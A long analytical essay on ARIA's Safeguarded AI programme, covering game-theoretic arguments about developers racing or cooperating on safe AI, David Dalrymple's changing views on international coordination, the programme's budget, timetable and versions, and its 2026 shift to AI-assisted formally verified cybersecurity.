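There are more than two developers. Suppose that, as in the two-player game, one racing rival is enough to undo the benefit of choosing the safe design, and that a developer has five rivals, each independently 90% likely to choose it. The chance that all five do so is 59%, barely above the 57% required. With ten such rivals, it is 35%. Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, is more hopeful about how many people would need to agree. In an interview published by Tom Reed, he said that fewer than ten people, including company heads and the leaders of a couple of countries, could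 probably slow AI down if they agreed to. He also said that none of the company heads want to act alone: "They only want to do the non-unilateral things." People behave this way in a stag hunt when they don't trust each other.

The model assumes that players do what they choose, so it leaves out the possibility that someone promises the safe design and races in secret. Dalrymple wanted the programme's modelling tools and proof checker to be open source so that they could become a global mechanism for countries to check certificates from each other's AI systems. That would let a rival confirm that a declared system meets the agreed rules, but it would not reveal an undeclared one. *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, discussed building guarantees into computer hardware, which could complement these checks. *An International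 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty to delay superintelligence until people can build it safely, and proposes ways to find and monitor existing AI chips. Such a treaty would not depend on a demonstration such as a certified power grid, but governments would have to agree to it first.

Version 1.2 added a section of modest proposals for international collaboration. Dalrymple suggested joint workshops, research visits, working groups and arrangements for sharing safety information, which the UK would pioneer. He hoped these would discourage developers from racing ahead at the expense of safety. The activities would focus on "ATAS-exempt countries", such as the United States, whose citizens do not need clearance under Britain's vetting scheme for foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. That focus was sensible for a British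 research programme, but it left out China, whose decisions would later matter most to Dalrymple's argument.

The players may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a mainstream accident at 50% and its rival puts it at 20%. By the rival's estimate, racing has the higher payoff whatever the other developer does, so the rival will race. The worried developer can predict this, and its best reply is to race too, for a payoff of 0.28 instead of 0.08. One sceptic is therefore enough to make both race, even if both fully accept the programme's results. A demonstration that guaranteed AI is safe gives the sceptic no evidence about how dangerous mainstream AI is.

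Critics of guaranteed safe AI have mostly argued about whether the guarantees are possible, and have said less about the strategic game between developers. One exception is a commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains the earlier Open Agency Architecture. The commenter doubted that the necessary "tax", the value developers would give up for safety, would be politically feasible even if the technology worked. Dalrymple tries to estimate with his model how large that tax could be before rivals refused it. On his numbers, they might give up about a third of the total value, but only if they were frightened enough of the alternative.

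### Dalrymple changes his mind

By July 2026 Dalrymple no longer considered international coordination feasible. In The Cognitive Revolution interview he said that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed it would follow once a safe method existed. He still thought the method was technically possible. One reason he changed his mind about coordination was a Reuters report of late 2025 about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing the most advanced chips. Whether or not the project succeeds, he said, it is credible enough to ruin the game-theoretic case for slowing down together. He added that a country can hide data centres under a mountain, and that they don't give off a detectable signature as nuclear tests do.

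His other reason was that alignment had gone better than he expected. He said coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but the perceived risk had been falling since about 2024. For many players, he said, slowing down had become a "dominated strategy", meaning one that does worse whatever the other side does. In Appendix B, the safe design is likewise dominated once the accident risk drops below 34%. He also said that some players would prefer racing even to everyone magically slowing down, which again makes the game a deadlock.

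His own view has moved in the same direction. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a dialogue from January 2026, he found it unlikely that scaled-up language models would end up killing everyone, and by July he put his overall estimate of doom below 5%. That figure includes other causes of disaster, such as engineered pandemics and war, so it is not an estimate of the accident risk in Appendix B. If developers put the accident risk at 5%, racing against a safe rival would have a payoff of 0.94, and they would cooperate only if the safe route delayed them by less than a year.

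Dalrymple may be too optimistic, since METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities. But rivals act on what they believe, so a belief that mainstream AI is safe undermines cooperation whether or not it is correct. Dalrymple allowed that a big enough warning shot could still change minds. He also thought that the United States and China could agree to limit misuse, for example by keeping their most capable models behind filters instead of releasing the weights, since both could do that and keep racing.

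Ammann's version 2.0 had already dropped the original theory of change in May 2026. Ammann wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", and that the programme would concentrate on improving societal resilience instead. Six months earlier, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) had given only the pace of AI progress as the reason for the programme's change of direction. International politics had also given the original plan little encouragement. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a London defence think tank, the 2025 summit was meant to continue building a global consensus on AI safety but instead revealed "deep fractures". Researchers can still agree on much of what to study, though that is much easier than agreeing to use only one approach. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus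 2026* (2026) sets out international scientific priorities for trustworthy AI, with verification as one topic among many and a separate chapter on societal resilience.

Resilience here means making software, hardware and critical infrastructure harder to attack or break. Dalrymple had always expected guaranteed AI to help with this, but as part of a plan that the main players would carry out together. Ammann made resilience the aim, and a major advantage is that a country can harden its own power grid without anyone else's consent. Version 2.0 still includes the hope of changing minds, under the name "discursive impact", the idea that deployed systems with guarantees will slowly change what engineers, regulators and safety researchers think is achievable.

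Dalrymple's own model partly supports the change. If developers race anyway, defences that cut the risk of a catastrophic accident from 50% to 20% raise each developer's payoff from 0.28 to 0.44, still well below the 0.66 they would get by cooperating. But at 20% risk the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so these defences would also remove the developers' selfish reason to stop racing.

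## What was the money to buy, and how did the plan change?

Versions 1.1 and 1.2 of Dalrymple's thesis give the order in which ARIA expected to open its funding calls and a diagram in which bigger boxes stand for higher estimated costs, but no budget in pounds or dated milestones. When version 1.0 came out, simeon c (2024), in *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, expected Dalrymple to award between £10 million and £50 million over three years. ARIA settled on £59 million, and its calls for proposals show how it planned to spend most of the money.

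### The budget and the timetable

TA1 had four parts. In TA1.1, researchers would define the mathematical language for world models, specifications and certificates. In TA1.2, software developers would turn this language into working tools, and in TA1.3 they would design ways for people to use them. In TA1.4, social scientists would study how the people affected by an AI system could agree on acceptable risks. The sums below come from ARIA's calls for theory, software, machine learning and applications.

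| Area | Money on offer | Awards planned |
|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | up to £3.5m for the first year | 10–16 |
| TA1.2 Backend and TA1.3 Human-computer interface | £14.2m | 3–6 |
| TA2 Machine Learning, Phase 1 | £1m | up to 5 |
| TA2 Machine Learning, Phase 2 | £18m | 1 |
| TA3 Applications, Phase 1 | £5.4m | about 10 |
| TA3 Applications, Phase 2 | £8.4m (£8.2m elsewhere in the same call) | 2–4 |

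These come to about £50.5m, which leaves £8.5m for everything else, including TA1.4 and later years of theory. Version 1.2 planned for two to four TA1.4 teams but gave no budget for them. The TA2 award was by far the largest, at 30% of the programme's budget.

Dates appeared in 2025, when ARIA told TA2 applicants what the other teams would deliver and when:

- **May 2026:** the TA2 organisation approves the requirements for the software tools.
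- **July 2026:** ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four areas.
- **September 2026:** the theorists hand over a full specification of the language.
- **August or September 2027:** the developers finish the tools, and the TA2 organisation takes over their maintenance.
- **End of 2027:** the application teams deliver deployable products or real pilots.

The schedule was tight and depended heavily on an organisation that did not exist yet. The application teams could use prototypes along the way, but they would have the finished tools for only about four months before their own deadline.

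### How the versions differ

According to Dalrymple's change notes, version 1.0 put the first applications call last. Readers worried that the tools might prove useless in practice, so version 1.1 moved that call to second, right after theory. The theorists could then learn what a grid operator or drug manufacturer needed before settling on a language.

Dalrymple made larger changes in version 1.2, whose Word file and accessible PDF are still labelled "v1.1" on their covers. ARIA now expected to fund TA2 through a single award, so he replaced TA2's formal subareas with four objectives: building world models, reasoning coherently about them, checking safety, and training controllers. He also accepted looser guarantees and dropped the word "guaranteed" from the subtitle.

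| | Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subtitle** | Constructing guaranteed safety | Constructing safety by design | None |
| **Machine learning** | Four subareas | Four objectives, one award | Cancelled |
| **Sociotechnical work** | Inside TA2 | TA1.4 | TA1.4 |
| **Applications** | TA3: grids, trials, supply chains and others | As in 1.1 | TA2: cybersecurity first |
| **Wider aim** | Consensus on guaranteed AI | As in 1.1, with plans for international collaboration | Societal resilience |

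In version 1.1, the organisation building the AI would also have designed the process for deciding whether to release it. Moving the sociotechnical work had the useful side effect of giving that task to independent academic groups. Under the later plan, they would do it in public and also scrutinise the TA2 organisation's own release decisions.

### Open tools and secret models

TA1 teams had to publish nearly everything. ARIA required them to release software under two permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2, and to pledge not to use any patents aggressively. Openness would help ideas spread, and it suited Dalrymple's hope that rival countries would one day check each other's AI systems with the same tools.

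TA2 work was to take place in a secure environment, with strict confidentiality agreements and protection against leaks of model weights or even of most concrete algorithmic ideas. In its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, ARIA preferred trade secrets to patents, which make an invention public. Dalrymple expected successful TA2 work to make accidents less likely but misuse substantially easier. A method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a saboteur's specification.

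The two policies are compatible because outsiders can check a certificate with open tools without seeing the model that found it. The terms for TA3 teams were between the two. Teams would own their products as usual, but ARIA asked for a non-commercial licence to use their data in TA1 and TA2 research.

### The organisation that ARIA wanted

ARIA did not allow companies or universities to host TA2 directly, because it did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. They could instead set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. ARIA worried that a need for profit might later override the organisation's mission, and it wanted a board whose only task was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. The organisation also had to be in the UK, so that most of the research and spending would take place there and the country would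 keep the benefit.

Applicants had to raise at least £3.6m from other funders, equal to 20% of ARIA's money, though those funders could make their pledges conditional on the award. The extra money would cover non-research costs and enlarge the research budget. Raising it was also a first step towards surviving without ARIA's funding, which would stop at the end of 2027.

ARIA was asking a lot of a new organisation. Phase 2 applicants could write up to 40 pages on governance, security, money and staff, and up to 10 on the technical plan. They needed founders who could run a secure laboratory and recruit leading machine-learning researchers on a two-year grant. Dalrymple had listed it as an open question in version 1.1 whether TA2 would attract strong enough participants, and ARIA warned in April 2025 that it might fund nobody.

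### The 2025 pivot

The competition was due to close on 1 October 2025, with interviews in November and a final decision by December. On 28 November, ARIA published an interview in which Dalrymple explained why there would be no winner.

Dalrymple had told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select no team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised they could stop so late in the process, but he quickly agreed, as did ARIA's chief executive.

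His reason was the pace of AI progress. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had exceeded expectations too. He now thought that many of the capabilities TA2 was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He did not blame the applicants, but an outsider cannot tell how much their quality mattered, since a strong team might still have been worth funding.

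ARIA moved the £18m to TA1 and then reviewed the applications. It cancelled TA3's second phase, which would have built the deployable products, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's programme page, TA3 was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original plan makes most sense if developers keep their most dangerous models private and release only certified products made with them. If anyone can use the models directly, a certified grid controller still helps the grid but does not keep the underlying capability away from attackers, so it becomes more urgent to protect the things they might attack.

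Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor, and Ammann took over as director.

### Version 2.0

Ammann's version 2.0, published in May 2026, starts from a different problem, which is that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. The programme now has two technical areas. TA1, renamed Tooling, keeps its four parts but now covers software, hardware and scientific models as well as physical systems. "TA2" now means Applications.

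The new TA1 is designed for large numbers of AI agents. Suppose that hundreds of them are verifying a firewall, the software that decides what traffic may enter a network. Each agent works on its own copy of a shared database, which stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. One agent writes a proof that no input can make the firewall overwrite its own memory. The database records this as a theorem only if the proof passes the checker, and the other agents can then build on it. If two agents make conflicting changes, the database identifies the requirement that the combination would violate. It also keeps failed attempts so that other agents can learn from them.

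People would spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, because a mistake there would remain even if the proof were perfect. TA1.3 is supposed to help them find gaps, for instance by showing them surprising cases that a specification allows. TA1.4 also has a new problem to solve, which is how a regulator who receives a valid proof can know that it describes the system actually in use.

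Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall as the first demonstration, because power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for signals that once travelled along dedicated wires. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the open-source tools, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than tests. Sharing the tools openly is a major change from the earlier plan for a secret laboratory, and it makes sense only if the capability will spread anyway.

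### Why cybersecurity?

The main precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, has since become ARIA's chief executive. HACMS teams put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a helicopter that could carry a crew, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. It included seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate from one another.

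HACMS showed that the method works, but it took a lot of work. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA notes that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million-line system would need about 2,900 person-years, and larger systems have tended to be harder to verify per line. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of this work. It also wants to move quickly because AI helps attackers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

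ARIA argues that defenders can have the advantage in what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks made only by sending data to a system. Such an attack works by making software do something its designers did not intend, so a proof that rules out all unintended behaviour would leave attackers nothing to exploit. Pure cyber excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical eavesdropping on hardware, and ARIA estimates that it accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even for these attacks, the argument holds only if the specification is complete and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

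The new focus is hard to reconcile with ARIA's earlier position. In August 2024, ARIA excluded verified software from its applications call because people already considered it possible and valuable, and the programme was meant to change people's minds. The best defence of the change is that almost nobody thought verification was affordable for large, ordinary software. If AI makes it affordable, that would change what people think is possible, though not in the way Dalrymple intended.

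The May 2026 call offered £20m. ARIA planned to fund three to six "Blue Teams", at £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build and verify important software, and one "Red Team" to attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, a week of attacks and a week for choosing a harder target. The essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, written from ARIA's side, urges applicants to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". ARIA pays for red-teaming because attackers may find what the specification left out, though Dalrymple had found the method inadequate as a test for release.

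By late November 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. Their targets ranged from software for containing AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices. The call remained open to new Blue Teams, with quarterly reviews, but ARIA had not confirmed the next dates and said it might make no awards in a given round.

The published figures now add up to more than the original total of £59m, which ARIA still gives as the programme's backing. The £18m for TA1, the £22m for cybersecurity and the earlier calls that went ahead come to about £64m, even without TA1.4. Probably some calls cost less than the amount on offer, or some of the sums overlap.

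### A prompt correction or a failed forecast?

ARIA stopped before it had spent the £18m, with two years of the programme left. It had set aside only £1m to help teams prepare proposals. Applicants bore much of the remaining burden, having written long plans and sought conditional funding for a prize that nobody won. Stopping was still better than continuing just to avoid embarrassment.

The forecast was still wrong. Both TA2 calls told applicants to predict how much general AI progress would improve their results, and to assume that this progress would not slow down. That was the right question, and ARIA later acted on the answer, but it could have settled the question itself before inviting 50-page applications.

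It is less clear that faster progress made TA2 unnecessary. General-purpose models have become far better at writing code and proofs, as the AI-written mathematics of 2026 shows, and that covers much of what TA2 was meant to do. But TA2 was also supposed to show, in simulation, that a certified controller could outperform uncertified rivals. Better models make that experiment easier, but version 2.0 does not assign anyone to run it. Ammann hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools mature and leaves open whether to hold another applications call in 2027, the programme's last year.

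The change also makes the programme more dependent on AI companies. If a model helps to write a specification that omits something, a proof checker cannot detect the omission. Ammann therefore lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### What lapsed and what the teams have produced

Without a TA2 organisation, nobody could approve the software requirements in May 2026 as planned, and nobody was due to maintain the tools after 2027. Ammann now lists their long-term upkeep among the problems to solve. The July 2026 choice of application areas and the promise of deployable products or pilots from TA3's teams by the end of 2027 both lapsed with TA3's second phase.

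After the pivot, ARIA kept its goal of a language specification by September 2026. It lists 22 funded theory projects, more than the 10 to 16 it first expected, and describes their intended joint output as a single definition the length of a dissertation. In late November, ARIA's programme page did not mention a finished version. Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project, wrote an April 2026 paper, cited in Version 2.0, on combining Lyapunov functions (mathematical certificates that a system is stable). The paper bears on Dalrymple's open question of how to combine proofs about the parts of a grid.

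ARIA funded nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA gives the most detail about SAILS, a team led by the start-up HASH that works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chains and identified promising uses for Safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is roughly what ARIA asked for in the first phase, which was always meant to be preparation. ARIA does not report a certified controller in use.

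The cybersecurity teams have had less time. If they started on 1 September 2026 as planned, their first cycle ended in late October. In late November, ARIA's programme page described only what the teams would attempt.
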